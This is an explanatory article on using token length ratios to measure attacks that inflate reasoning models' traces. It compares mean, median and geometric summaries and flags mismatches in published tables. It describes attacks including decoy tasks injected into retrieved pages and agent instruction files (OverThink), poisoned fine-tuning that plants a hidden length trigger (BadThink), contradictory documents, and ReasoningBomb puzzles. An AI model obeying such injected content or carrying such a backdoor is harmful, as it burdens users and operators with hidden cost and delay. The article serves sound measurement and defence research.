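# Length ratios as a measure of adversarial effects on reasoning models

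## What does counting a reasoning model's tokens measure?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The tokeniser, the component that splits the text, determines how many tokens a word takes. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which takes four tokens, or seven with a single typing error.

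The model generates a response one token at a time, appending each token to the text so far and running again on the longer text to compute the next. It stops when it generates a special token that marks the end of the output. It also stops if it reaches the token limit, the maximum number of tokens allowed in one response, even if it hasn't given an answer.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. The text before the answer is called the reasoning trace. A special token usually marks the end of the trace, so whoever runs the model can count reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately. Some providers, including OpenAI, hide the trace from users but still charge for it. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) notes that reasoning tokens are billed as output, at the same price as answer tokens.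 A user can therefore pay for thousands of hidden tokens to get a two-line reply.

Each generated token requires another pass through the model, so more tokens usually mean more time and more money. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that increase the resources neural networks use, describes the work of generation as linear in the number of steps, so twice the tokens take roughly twice the work. The time and energy per token also vary somewhat with the length of the preceding text and how the server groups requests. Si, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the link in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, using an eight-billion-parameter open model derived from DeepSeek-R1. On 50 grade-school maths problems, their attack raised the average output from 839 tokens to 2,074, the time per response from 22.2 seconds to 54.9,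 and the energy from 4,712 joules to 12,827. Tokens and time both grew by a factor of about 2.5, and energy by about 2.7.

To measure what an attack does to a reasoning model, researchers first run an unaltered problem, the clean input, and count the tokens the model generates. They then alter the problem or add to it to change the model's behaviour, run this adversarial input on the same model, and count again. The length ratio is the second count divided by the first. Suppose the clean run takes 400 tokens and the adversarial run 6,000, a ratio of 15. At the price Kumar and colleagues quote for o1-pro, an unusually expensive OpenAI model of 2025 at $600 per million output tokens, the clean run would cost 24 cents and the adversarial run $3.60. Kumar and colleagues recorded similar counts on a question about the first human landing on Mars: 384 reasoning tokens with a clean web page as context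 and 5,888 with a page they had tampered with. In both runs the model replied correctly that nobody has landed there.

### What counts as an adversarial input

Researchers have applied the comparison to inputs that differ a good deal in who would write them and why:

- Unrelated tasks in retrieved documents, where an attacker places a demanding problem in a web page or file that an application fetches to answer somebody else's question.
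- Irrelevant sentences added to a question. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, append short text with no bearing on a maths problem, and their aim is a wrong answer.
- Contradictory or unanswerable problems. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, remove a number that the solution needs, or join the story of one word problem to the question of another.
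- Triggers planted by poisoned training data. In the attack of Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadThink*, tampered fine-tuning examples teach a model to write a far longer trace whenever a chosen phrase appears and to behave normally otherwise. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the traces grew more than 17-fold.
- Inputs that make reasoning stop early, such as those in *Process or Result?* (2025), which led DeepSeek-R1 to break off and return no final answer.

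*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, sorts the attacks that lengthen reasoning into three groups: those that use planted triggers, those that use retrieved content, and those that use perturbations to interfere with normal stopping. The attack of Si and colleagues belongs to the third group because it adds ten optimised tokens to a question to delay the end of the model's reasoning trace.

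Some of these inputs can arise without an attacker. Someone who forgets to type a number into a word problem has written a question with a missing premise, and the model reacts the same way whether or not the omission was deliberate. The word "adversarial" therefore describes how the experimenter uses the input, and the token count does not indicate intent.

### From sponge examples to reasoning length

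Computer security traditionally distinguishes three targets for an attacker: confidentiality (learning what should stay secret), integrity (making a system give wrong results) and availability (making it slow or unusable). For years, research on attacks against neural networks dealt almost entirely with confidentiality and integrity. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), another survey, credits Shumailov and colleagues with extending this research to availability.

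Shumailov and colleagues started from the observation that a network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size. They gave two reasons. Some hardware skips multiplications by zero, so an input that leaves fewer zeros inside the network takes more work to process. And a model that generates text makes more passes when the input or the output breaks into more tokens. They searched for inputs that exploited these differences and named them sponge examples, because they soak up energy. On language models, sponge examples frequently raised energy use and delay by a factor of 30. A 50-character input to Microsoft's Azure translation service raised its response time from one millisecond to six seconds. The effect on image models was weaker.

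*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect by tampering with a model's training, so that the model used more energy on every input. This attack is a precursor of the planted triggers listed above, which take effect only when their phrase appears.

Other researchers targeted the generation loop. Gu and colleagues describe NMTSloth, an attack on machine translation that changes a single character or token of the source sentence to delay the end of the output, if possible until the system reaches its length limit. Across three public translation systems, it increased latency on ordinary processors by between 85% and 3,153%. Such increases were possible because output limits were high. Gu and colleagues examined 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 had a maximum output of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a translated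 sentence normally needs. Attacks on image captioning similarly altered pictures to produce longer captions.

*Inducing Overthink* (2026) credits research from 2024 with finding that a language model's energy use and delay are directly proportional to the length of its output. Researchers then used this finding to design attacks that prolong the output. *Chatter Attack* (2026) describes earlier hardware-oriented techniques, which raise the activity inside a network, as not directly applicable to current language models.

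Reasoning models then widened the range over which length can vary. A translation is normally about as long as the original, so a reader notices if it is ten times as long. A reasoning trace has no normal length, and the reader may never see it. Even without an attacker, a model can produce a long, repetitive trace for a sum such as 2 + 3. In 2025 several groups, including those of Kumar, Si and Liu, published attacks that specifically targeted the trace and were meant to leave the answer unchanged. Work has continued on newer systems. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) covers ten models, three of them commercial reasoning models, and *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026) includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

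### Why researchers count tokens

Gu and colleagues found many measures in the papers they surveyed, including delay in milliseconds, arithmetic operations, joules, frames per second and collision rates, and they warn that the results are often not comparable. For reasoning models, however, the token count has become the usual main measure, mostly for practical reasons.

Token counts are very easy to collect. A commercial model's programming interface typically returns the count with the response, so a researcher doesn't need access to the model's weights. Energy is harder to measure. Si and colleagues ran their open models on a single graphics processor, read its power use through the manufacturer's software, and repeated every run three times to reduce noise. Nobody outside the provider can measure power use this way for a model such as o3-mini.

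Counting tokens also requires no answer key, whereas judging correctness requires reference answers or a grader. Kumar and colleagues used a second language model as the grader and corrected its errors by hand. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether a model had recognised that a question was unanswerable. Two of their four datasets had no reference answers, but they could still report an average length for all four.

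Finally, the token count is tied to the cost of running the model. According to *ReasoningBomb*, token counts "directly reflect the computational cost", and *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* measures inference cost entirely in tokens, counting those in the prompt, the reasoning, the output after it, and the reasoning and output combined. Token counts are a sensible measure for an attack meant only to raise that cost. Checking the answers could miss such an attack altogether because, as Gu and colleagues stress, it may leave the answer unchanged by design.

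### Three readings of a longer trace

The trouble is that researchers ask the same number to stand for three different things: resource use, disturbed reasoning and harm to the user.

A token count most directly measures resource use. If a model generates 6,000 tokens instead of 400, someone has to pay for roughly 5,600 more passes through the model. Who pays depends on the contract. Kumar and colleagues note that many chatbots and assistants are free or charge a flat subscription, so the company behind the application absorbs the extra cost and the user pays nothing more.

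Treating longer responses as a sign of disturbed reasoning assumes that an undisturbed model would have written less. *MSCR* (2025) makes this assumption. Replacing one word in a maths question lowered the accuracy of nearly all of twelve language models and lengthened their responses, which the paper interprets as a sign that their reasoning becomes lengthy and complex under attack. Fan and colleagues have a better case for the assumption, because an unanswerable question should need only a short trace. On 582 grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,226 tokens per response with the problem intact and 3,246 with a necessary number removed. On such questions, reasoning models often repeated themselves, rereading the question and guessing at what the user had meant.

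Even here, length alone would have been hard to interpret. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,200 tokens on harder competition problems with nothing removed, about 2.6 times its average on the intact grade-school problems. Removing a number from the grade-school problems produced nearly the same increase. The size of the increase also did not show how well a model handled the missing number. OpenAI's o1 went from 348 tokens to 838, a factor of 2.4, which is close to DeepSeek-R1's. But o1 recognised the gap and declined to answer, or asked for the missing information, in 55.7% of cases, against 16.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Fan and colleagues could see this difference only because they reported the abstain rate as well as the length.

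Harm to the user is the loosest of the three readings. A user may be harmed by a wrong, late or missing answer or by a larger bill, and any of these can occur without the others. Accuracy did not fall in the experiment by Si and colleagues that more than doubled the length of the output. When DeepSeek-R1 stopped and returned nothing, a token count would not have shown that the user had no answer. Irrelevant sentences that produce a wrong answer harm the user whether or not the trace gets longer.

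Delay is similar. Gu and colleagues argue that the same increase at the level of the model can be harmless or catastrophic for the system around it, depending on the system's slack, its existing limits and what happens when a result is late. An extra half-minute hardly matters to a program that summarises documents overnight, but it may make a live assistant unusable. Kumar and colleagues add that long responses can delay other users of the same service, including some who never sent an adversarial input. They also describe a case in which the trace uses up the whole token limit and the customer pays for an empty response.

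## How is a length ratio calculated?

For one problem, the length ratio is r = a / c, where a is the token count on the adversarial input and c the count on the clean input. A ratio below 1 means that the response became shorter. (Some studies report an output-to-input ratio instead, which divides by the length of the prompt and is a different quantity.)

Most studies cover many problems, so researchers have to combine the single ratios into one figure. They can do this in several ways, and the results can differ a great deal on the same data. Suppose a model attempts five problems, once clean and once under attack:

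| Problem | Clean tokens (c) | Adversarial tokens (a) | Length ratio (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 |

The attack lengthened the two shortest responses and had no effect on the other three. In the formulas below, n is the number of problems, subscripts identify individual problems, ln is the natural logarithm, and exp is its inverse.

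| Summary | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | middle value of r₁, …, rₙ | 1.0 | What happened to a typical problem? |
| Ratio of means | (a₁ + … + aₙ) / (c₁ + … + cₙ) | 1.3 | By what factor did total token use grow? |
| Geometric mean | exp[(ln r₁ + … + ln rₙ) / n] | 1.8 | What was the average proportional change, if a doubling and a halving cancel out? |
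| Ratio of medians | median of a / median of c | 2.0 | How far did the middle of the range of lengths move? |
| Mean of ratios | (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n | 3.0 | What was the average multiple, if every problem counts equally? |
| Exceedance rate | number of problems with r above t, divided by n | 20% for t = 2 | How often did the length grow by more than a chosen factor t? |

A paper could therefore correctly report either that this attack triples the length of responses or that it leaves the typical length unchanged.

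### Why the summaries disagree

The ratio of means compares totals. The five clean runs used 7,700 tokens and the five adversarial runs used 10,000, which is 1.3 times as many. This is the natural figure for someone who pays for the tokens. It also equals the average of the single-problem ratios, weighted by each problem's share of the clean tokens. Problem 5 gets 52% of the weight and problem 1 less than 3%, so the tenfold increase on problem 1 has little effect on the result. The mean of ratios gives each problem a weight of 20%, so problem 1 alone contributes 2.0 of the final 3.0.

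Readers can calculate a ratio of means from two published averages, but the mean of ratios, the geometric mean, the median ratio and the exceedance rate all require the counts for each problem, which papers often leave out.

The mean of ratios depends on which run is the numerator. Dividing clean by adversarial lengths in the example gives 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.72. This would make a clean response 72% as long as an adversarial one, so the attack would lengthen responses by a factor of about 1.4. Dividing adversarial by clean lengths gave an average of 3.0 for the same data. Researchers who measure computer speed have known about this problem for decades. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) gives an example in which averaging several speedups makes a new system appear 2.6 times as fast as the old one. The geometric mean shows no difference between the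 two systems, whichever is the baseline.

This consistency is the main argument for the geometric mean. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recommends it for results divided by a baseline. *Accounting statement analysis at industry level* (2023) argues more generally that calculating a ratio already assumes that relative differences matter, so it makes no sense to return to ordinary averages afterwards. The geometric mean of the ratios also equals the ratio of the geometric means, so "ratio of means" and "mean of ratios" give the same result. In the example, the geometric means are 1,741 adversarial and 956 clean tokens, which again gives a ratio of 1.8.

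The geometric mean has its own drawbacks. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* warns that it has no simple interpretation in general and can itself mislead. No problem in the example grew by a factor of 1.8, and neither did the total. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) adds that it is undefined when the data contain a zero. That can happen here if a model skips its reasoning altogether on some input. (If the clean count is zero, even the single ratio is undefined.)

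The same paper describes the geometric mean as less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary average. If the response to problem 1 had been 20,000 tokens long instead of 2,000, the mean of ratios would rise from 3.0 to 21, the ratio of means from 1.3 to 3.6, and the geometric mean from 1.8 to 2.9. The median ratio would stay at 1.0 and the ratio of medians at 2.0. Whether that stability is useful depends on the question, because an operator may need to know about a single very long response.

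The ratio of medians is easy to confuse with the median ratio. The median clean length is 1,000, which belongs to problem 3. After the attack, the lengths in order are 1,000, 1,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000, so the median is 2,000, which belongs to problem 1 or problem 4. The ratio of medians, 2.0, therefore compares different problems, although the length for problem 3 did not change. A ratio of medians makes most sense when the clean and adversarial runs used different problems, so there are no pairs to compare.

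An exceedance rate shows how often the length ratio passes a threshold, but not how large the increases are. Rajeev and colleagues reported their length results in this form. The rate also depends on whether the threshold itself counts. Problem 2 exactly doubled in length, so the rate in the example is 20% if the threshold is "more than 2" and 40% if it is "at least 2".

Lengths vary between repeated runs of the same problem even when the input does not, so calculating a ratio also requires a way to combine these runs. For the similar case of running times, *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) recommends first averaging the repeated runs of each problem, normally with an arithmetic mean, and then combining the ratios across problems with a geometric mean. It notes that experts disagree about which mean is best.

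### OverThink's objective and measures

OverThink, the attack that Kumar and colleagues developed, shows how these choices work out in a real study. They call the unrelated task planted in the retrieved document a decoy. They write q for the user's question, z for the clean document and R(q, z) for the number of reasoning tokens, and they set two conditions for an altered document z*:

- Longer reasoning: R(q, z*) must be much larger than R(q, z).
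- Same answer: the answer must remain similar to the one the model gives with the clean document, with no trace of the alteration.

In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the document that maximises E[R(q, z*) | answer unchanged]. E is the expected value, used because the model may generate a different number of tokens on each run. The vertical bar means that only runs with an unchanged answer count. Maximising this expected length also maximises the length ratio, because the clean average in the denominator is fixed for a given question.

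To check the second condition, Kumar and colleagues score each response twice. Accuracy is 1 if the claims in the answer match the reference facts and 0 otherwise. Contextual correctness is 1 if the answer deals only with the user's question, 0.5 if it mixes in material from the decoy, and 0 if it is entirely about the decoy. A response can score well on one and badly on the other, for instance by answering correctly and then mentioning the solution to an unrelated puzzle. The published tables list average tokens, accuracy and contextual correctness in separate columns, so they don't show how long the traces were in only the runs that kept the right answer, which is the quantity in the formal objective.

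In a test on OpenAI's o1, a simple decoy raised the average number of reasoning tokens from 922 to 6,110, a factor of 6.63. The extra columns show that the attack was less successful than this ratio alone suggests. Accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, contextual correctness fell to 50%, and the visible answers grew from 221 tokens to 1,008, so a user would probably have noticed. Two other approaches, rewording the context and automatically optimising it, shortened the reasoning to 0.78 and 0.64 of its clean length, and accuracy fell to 60% in both cases.

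### The comparison of attack variants

The main comparison covers four variants of OverThink on FreshQA, a set of factual questions that Kumar and colleagues paired with Wikipedia pages. In the "general" variants, the attacker adds the same text to any page. In the "tailored" variants, the attacker fits the text to each page. Both types appear with and without an automated search for decoys that produce longer reasoning. The third-to-last column is recalculated from the published averages.

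| Model and variant | Average reasoning tokens | Published multiple | Recalculated | Accuracy | Contextual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, no attack | 751 | 1× | 1× | 100% | 100% |
| o1, tailored | 1,711 | 2.3× | 2.3× | 100% | 100% |
| o1, general | 7,313 | 9.7× | 9.7× | 100% | 100% |
| o1, tailored with search | 5,850 | 7.8× | 7.8× | 100% | 90% |
| o1, general with search | 13,555 | 18.1× | 18.0× | 100% | 100% |
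| DeepSeek-R1, no attack | 711 | 1× | 1× | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, tailored | 1,868 | 4.8× | **2.6×** | 80% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, general | 2,872 | 4.0× | 4.0× | 80% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, tailored with search | 6,980 | 5.9× | **9.8×** | 100% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1, general with search | 7,489 | 10.5× | 10.5× | 80% | 100% |

In the best-known result, the mean number of reasoning tokens on o1 rose from 751 to 13,555. Dividing the means gives a ratio of 18.0. Visible answers are not counted, and they became slightly shorter, from 102 tokens to 98. Including them would lower the ratio to 16.0.

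Two published multiples for DeepSeek-R1 do not match the averages beside them. The multiple for the tailored variant is published as 4.8×, but the averages give 2.6× (1,868 divided by 711). With the search added, the published multiple is 5.9×, but the averages give 9.8×. The other six multiples agree with the averages to within rounding. On DeepSeek-R1, the tailored text without search worked better than the general text according to the published multiples (4.8× against 4.0×), but worse according to the averages.

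Several things could explain the gap. The two figures might be means of ratios, which can be higher or lower than the ratio of means depending on whether short or long traces grew most, though it would be odd to change the formula for only two rows out of eight. They might also be based on a different set of clean runs. A clean average of about 390 tokens would give the 4.8×, and one of about 1,180 would give the 5.9×. Neither average is implausible for this model. Someone may also have miscopied a number or kept one from an earlier draft. The averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the counts for each question could be.

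Each row of the comparison also covers only five questions, so an accuracy of 80% means one wrong answer, and the 40% for the simple decoy means two right answers. The clean averages are uncertain as well. Kumar and colleagues report 751 ± 410 tokens for o1 and 711 ± 635 for DeepSeek-R1. If the number after ± is the standard deviation across the five questions, the standard error of o1's clean average is 410 / √5, or about 183 tokens. If the adversarial average stays fixed, lowering or raising the clean average by that amount changes the 18× ratio to 24× or 15×. The same calculation changes DeepSeek-R1's 10.5× ratio to about 18× or 7.5×.

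On the same dataset, o1's clean token count was 922 in the test of the simple decoy and 751 in the comparison of variants. Dividing the simple decoy's 6,110 tokens by 751 instead of 922 would have raised the length ratio from 6.63× to 8.1×.

When Kumar and colleagues searched for decoys, they accounted for noise by running each candidate several times and scoring it by the average logarithm of the reasoning-token count. They explain that the search otherwise reacted too strongly to small random increases. This score is the logarithm of the geometric mean, so one unusually long run counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. If one decoy produces 1,000 tokens in three runs and 16,000 in a fourth, and another produces 3,000 every time, the first has the higher ordinary average (4,750 against 3,000). The search would prefer the second, which has the higher geometric mean (3,000 against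 2,000). The published tables, however, use ordinary averages.

### The larger runs

The larger tests are better evidence, but they cover only the general variant without the search, which was too expensive to run at this scale. Kumar and colleagues used 100 questions from FreshQA, 100 from SQuAD, which pairs each question with a short Wikipedia passage, and 150 from MuSR. MuSR's stories are several hundred words long and require reasoning in several steps. Its three tasks are to identify a murderer, work out where a character would look for an object, and assign people to jobs. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens for clean and adversarial inputs, with the published multiple in brackets.

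| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR: murder, object, team |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 6×, 10×, 6× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 2×, 2×, 1× |
| o3-mini | 560 → 2,180 (4×) | 140 → 4,900 (35×) | 8×, 6×, 5× |
| o4-mini | 100 → 3,680 (9×) | 390 → 3,310 (36×) | 10×, 12×, 5× |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 6×, 7×, 5× |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 5×, 6×, 3× |
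| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 3×, 3×, 3× |
| Grok | 960 → 10,590 (11×) | 430 → 11,730 (27×) | 11×, 8×, 7× |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 5×, 3×, 3× |

The averages in the o4-mini row also don't match the published ratios, since they give 37× on FreshQA and 8.5× on SQuAD, nearly the reverse of the published 9× and 36×. Swapping the two clean averages would give about 9× and 33×, so they may have been switched in the table, but that is a guess.

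The highest multiple, 46×, is for o1 on SQuAD, mainly because o1's clean runs on that task were short. Under attack, o1 generated between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on each of the five tasks. Its clean average ranged from 160 tokens on SQuAD to 1,300 on the murder mysteries, so the multiple ranged from 46× down to 6×. For o1, it would be more informative to report that the attack added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens on every task. For DeepSeek-R1, the attack added about 4,200 tokens on SQuAD but only a few hundred on the MuSR tasks, so its small multiples on those tasks do reflect a weaker effect.

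Comparisons between models have the same problem. On SQuAD, Grok generated more tokens under attack than o1 (11,730 against 7,440) but has a lower length ratio, because its clean traces were also longer. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) describes an equivalent problem in tests of computer processors. If each system is measured against its own baseline, a system can be faster in both conditions and still receive the worse score. A higher length ratio therefore doesn't show that a model wastes more tokens under attack, or that it is less robust in absolute terms.

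The same effect can appear within a single model. OpenAI lets users choose o1's reasoning effort, and Kumar and colleagues ran the general variant at all three settings. The average rose from 345 tokens to 4,940 (14.3×) at low effort, from 751 to 7,313 (9.7×) at medium and from 806 to 10,176 (12.6×) at high. Low effort has the largest ratio but the smallest increase, 4,595 tokens compared with 9,370 at high effort.

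The larger runs also show that sample size can affect the ratio. On FreshQA with the general variant, o1 averaged 7,313 tokens over five questions and 7,150 over 100. The ratio was 9.7× for five questions but 13× for 100, again because the clean average differed.

Accuracy changed much less than length in these runs, and it sometimes improved. For o1, it rose from 91% to 95% on FreshQA, stayed at 100% on SQuAD, and changed by between −4 and +8 percentage points on the three MuSR tasks. The largest drop was 14 points, for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries, while DeepSeek-R1 gained 10 points on object placement. Contextual correctness never fell below 93%. On average, the attack largely met its second condition, but a length ratio alone would not show the exceptions.

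A 2026 revision of the paper extends the method to coding agents, programs in which a reasoning model writes and runs code over many steps. Kumar and colleagues placed decoys in code, README files and the instruction files that the agents load. They used 90 clean and 90 adversarial samples and report increases of up to 17×. The count is harder to interpret here because the agent sometimes wrote a program to solve the decoy instead of reasoning through it.

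## Why do published ratios range from about 2 to almost 300?

The attack by Si and colleagues made responses about 2.5 times as long, while *ReasoningBomb* has a headline figure of 286.69×. The two studies use different denominators, so these figures don't show that the second attack is over a hundred times as strong. Even among studies that calculate a true length ratio, the choice of denominator explains much of the variation.

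Let L be the length of the clean response and A the number of tokens that the attack adds. The adversarial response is then L + A tokens long, and the length ratio is

r = (L + A) / L = 1 + A / L

An attack that adds 6,000 tokens has a ratio of 31 on a problem that normally takes 200 tokens, 7 on one that takes 1,000, and 2 on one that takes 6,000. If the number of added tokens doesn't depend on the problem, the attack looks strong on easy problems and weak on hard ones. The same happens if an attack pushes every response to about the same total length, as OverThink nearly did on o1. The ratio stays the same across problems only if the added tokens grow in proportion to the normal length, for instance if the attack makes the model recheck every step of its solution.

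### BadThink and its loop baseline

BadThink, the attack with a planted trigger, offers a rough test, because Liu and colleagues ran it with the same settings on easy and hard problems. They fine-tuned models on 500 examples and tampered with 30% of them. Each tampered example had a long passage of plausible but empty deliberation before the original reasoning, and the answer stayed the same. The minimum length of this padding was 20,000 or 40,000 in the main experiments. (The paper calls the unit words in one place, and characters or tokens in others.)

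They used four measures:

- Reasoning inflation ratio: the mean of the length ratios, counting only reasoning tokens.
- Attack success rate: the share of runs in which the trace more than doubles, which is an exceedance rate with a threshold of 2.
- Triggered accuracy change: the accuracy of the original model compared with that of the tampered model when the trigger is present.
- Benign accuracy drop: the same comparison without the trigger, to check that the tampered model otherwise behaves normally.

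The denominator is somewhat unclear even here. The inflation ratio divides by the original model's trace length, but the formula for the attack's objective divides by the tampered model's trace length without the trigger. The two denominators are equal only if the tampering doesn't change the trace length when the trigger is absent.

The table gives the results for a padding length of 20,000. The fourth column is calculated from the published ratios.

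| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Clean-length factor that would explain the gap | Accuracy change, MATH-500 and GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 9.71× | 33.72× | 3.8 | −21%, −44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 9.50× | 39.97× | 4.6 | −14%, −27% |
| OpenR1 7B | 8.64× | 30.01× | 3.8 | 0%, 0% |
| Light-R1 7B | 12.44× | 35.87× | 3.0 | −13%, −40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 7.10× | 34.08× | 5.4 | +5%, 0% |
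| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 9.35× | 34.62× | 4.0 | 0%, 0% |

Every model had a much higher ratio on the grade-school problems of GSM8K than on the competition problems of MATH-500. Liu and colleagues suggest that GSM8K's shorter, less structured questions invite more open-ended reasoning. A simpler possible explanation, based on the formula, is that clean traces are shorter on GSM8K, so the same number of added tokens produces a higher ratio. For this to explain the whole difference, the 32B model's clean traces would have to be (34.62 − 1) / (9.35 − 1), or about 4.0, times as long on MATH-500 as on GSM8K. Across the six models, this factor ranges from 3.0 to 5.4.

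Those factors are plausible, given that Fan and colleagues found a factor of about 2.6 for DeepSeek-R1 between grade-school and competition problems. BadThink's ratios on AIME, a harder competition, were lower still, at about 4.83× for the 2024 problems and 5.03× for the 2025 problems. But the evidence is indirect, because BadThink's results don't include clean lengths for each dataset. The only clean length is in a rounded example for a 32B model, where a response grows from about 300 to about 10,000 tokens.

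The attackers could also change the ratio by changing the amount of padding. On GSM8K, minimum lengths of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 produced ratios of about 3.84×, 7.54× and 14.04×. A ratio from this attack therefore depends on both the model and a setting the attackers chose.

By the paper's printed formula, a negative change would mean that accuracy improved, but the discussion of the loop baseline treats it as a loss. A loss is also more plausible, because Light-R1's change on GSM8K was −85.71% with a padding length of 40,000, and a gain that large would mean that the original model had failed about half or more of these grade-school problems. So the claim that the attack preserves answers holds fairly well for the two largest models and poorly for several of the smaller ones. Each test had only 15 inputs, and Liu and colleagues screened out outliers and degenerate traces.

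For comparison, the DeepSeek 7B model was also trained on examples that repeated the original reasoning in a loop. With 12 repetitions, the ratio reached 203.60× on GSM8K and 46.04× on MATH-500, while the optimised padding never exceeded 63.85× on that model. The highest ratio in the study therefore came from the crude baseline, which also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 29%. A simple classifier could tell the baseline's traces from clean ones 89% of the time, compared with 67% for the optimised padding.

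Repeating a trace 12 times should make it about 12 times as long on any dataset, so a ratio of 203.60× is unexpectedly high. On GSM8K, three and six repetitions gave 5.83× and 8.43×, but nine gave 141.25×. This jump suggests that the model stopped copying a fixed number of repeats and began looping without a natural end. The average also includes the roughly 10% of runs in which the trace did not double in length.

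### A test with known clean lengths

In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) published the clean lengths that are missing for BadThink. Their attack targets retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. For each question, they planted one document whose claims contradict each other. They tested five commercial models on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from MuSiQue, all of which require several facts and some numerical reasoning.

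The table shows average reasoning tokens. The added tokens and ratios are recalculated from the published averages.

| Model | HotpotQA: clean, added | Ratio | MuSiQue: clean, added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383, 7,613 | 20.9× | 638, 8,083 | 13.7× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549, 9,172 | 6.9× | 2,274, 10,251 | 5.5× |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252, 53,413 | 24.7× | 3,270, 67,305 | 21.6× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941, 8,854 | 10.4× | 1,276, 9,000 | 8.1× |
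| GPT-5.1 | 447, 2,928 | 7.5× | 970, 4,194 | 5.3× |

The attack added more tokens on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA for all five models, yet all five ratios were lower on MuSiQue, because the clean traces there were longer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of added tokens differed by less than 2% between the two datasets, but the clean trace was 36% longer on MuSiQue, so the ratio fell from 10.4× to 8.1×.

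As with OverThink, comparing models by their ratios can be misleading. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Plus have similar ratios, but the attack added seven times as many tokens on Qwen-Plus as on DeepSeek-R1.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the mean of ratios, which ranged from 12.7× to 43.5× and was higher than the ratio of means in all ten cases. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on HotpotQA, it was 20.7× compared with 6.9×. The size of this gap is informative because the two summaries have an exact relationship:

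ratio of means = mean of ratios + cov(r, L) / mean of L

Here cov(r, L) is the covariance between the length ratio and the clean length across questions. The ratio of means can be lower than the mean of the ratios only if this covariance is negative, so questions with shorter clean traces must have tended to have higher ratios. The denominator therefore affects ratios within each dataset as well as between datasets. Some of the effect within datasets may be chance, because a clean run that happens to be short raises the ratio for that question.

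Accuracy rose in all ten cases, in one from 35% to 69%. This is probably because one of the planted claims contains the reference figure, which gave the adversarial run information that the clean run may have lacked. If so, the accuracy results are only weak evidence that the contradictions did not harm the reasoning.

### ReasoningBomb's output-to-input ratio

*ReasoningBomb* trains a language model to write short puzzles that cause other models to reason for a very long time. Each puzzle is new, so it has no clean version to compare against. The paper instead reports the ratio of output length to prompt length. This follows network security, where an "amplification factor" is the size of a server's reply divided by the size of the request that caused it.

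The attack had three versions, with maximum prompt lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens:

| Average prompt length | Average tokens generated | Output-to-input ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17,096 | 286.69× |
| 181 | 18,759 | 103.66× |
| 375 | 17,570 | 46.83× |

The ratio fell by a factor of six, but the number of generated tokens changed by less than 10%. The middle version produced the most tokens, although its ratio was barely a third of the highest. Nearly all of the variation in the ratio comes from the length of the prompt.

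The paper argues for short prompts on the grounds that if a provider stops every response at a fixed number of tokens, and an attack always reaches that number, a shorter prompt gives a higher ratio. But the paper also assumes that the attacker has a subscription that limits the number of messages and doesn't charge per token. Such an attacker pays no more for a prompt of 375 tokens than for one of 60. The number of tokens each message causes the provider to generate is therefore the more relevant measure, and the output-to-input ratio is a poor guide to it.

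Ordinary questions can also have high ratios. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had a ratio of 36.14×, and unaltered problems from AIME 2024 had 96.62×, close to that of the middle version of the attack. AutoDoS, an older attack, caused the models to generate 11,585 tokens on average but had a ratio of only 2.22× because its prompts averaged 5,215 tokens. The highest ReasoningBomb ratio is 129 times that of AutoDoS, but the output is only about 1.5 times as long.

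*ReasoningBomb* also claims that its puzzles produce 6–7 times as many tokens as benign queries. This is closer to a length ratio, but it compares the puzzles with unrelated questions. For the middle version, the result depends heavily on which questions one chooses:

| Denominator for the 18,759 tokens | Tokens | Result |
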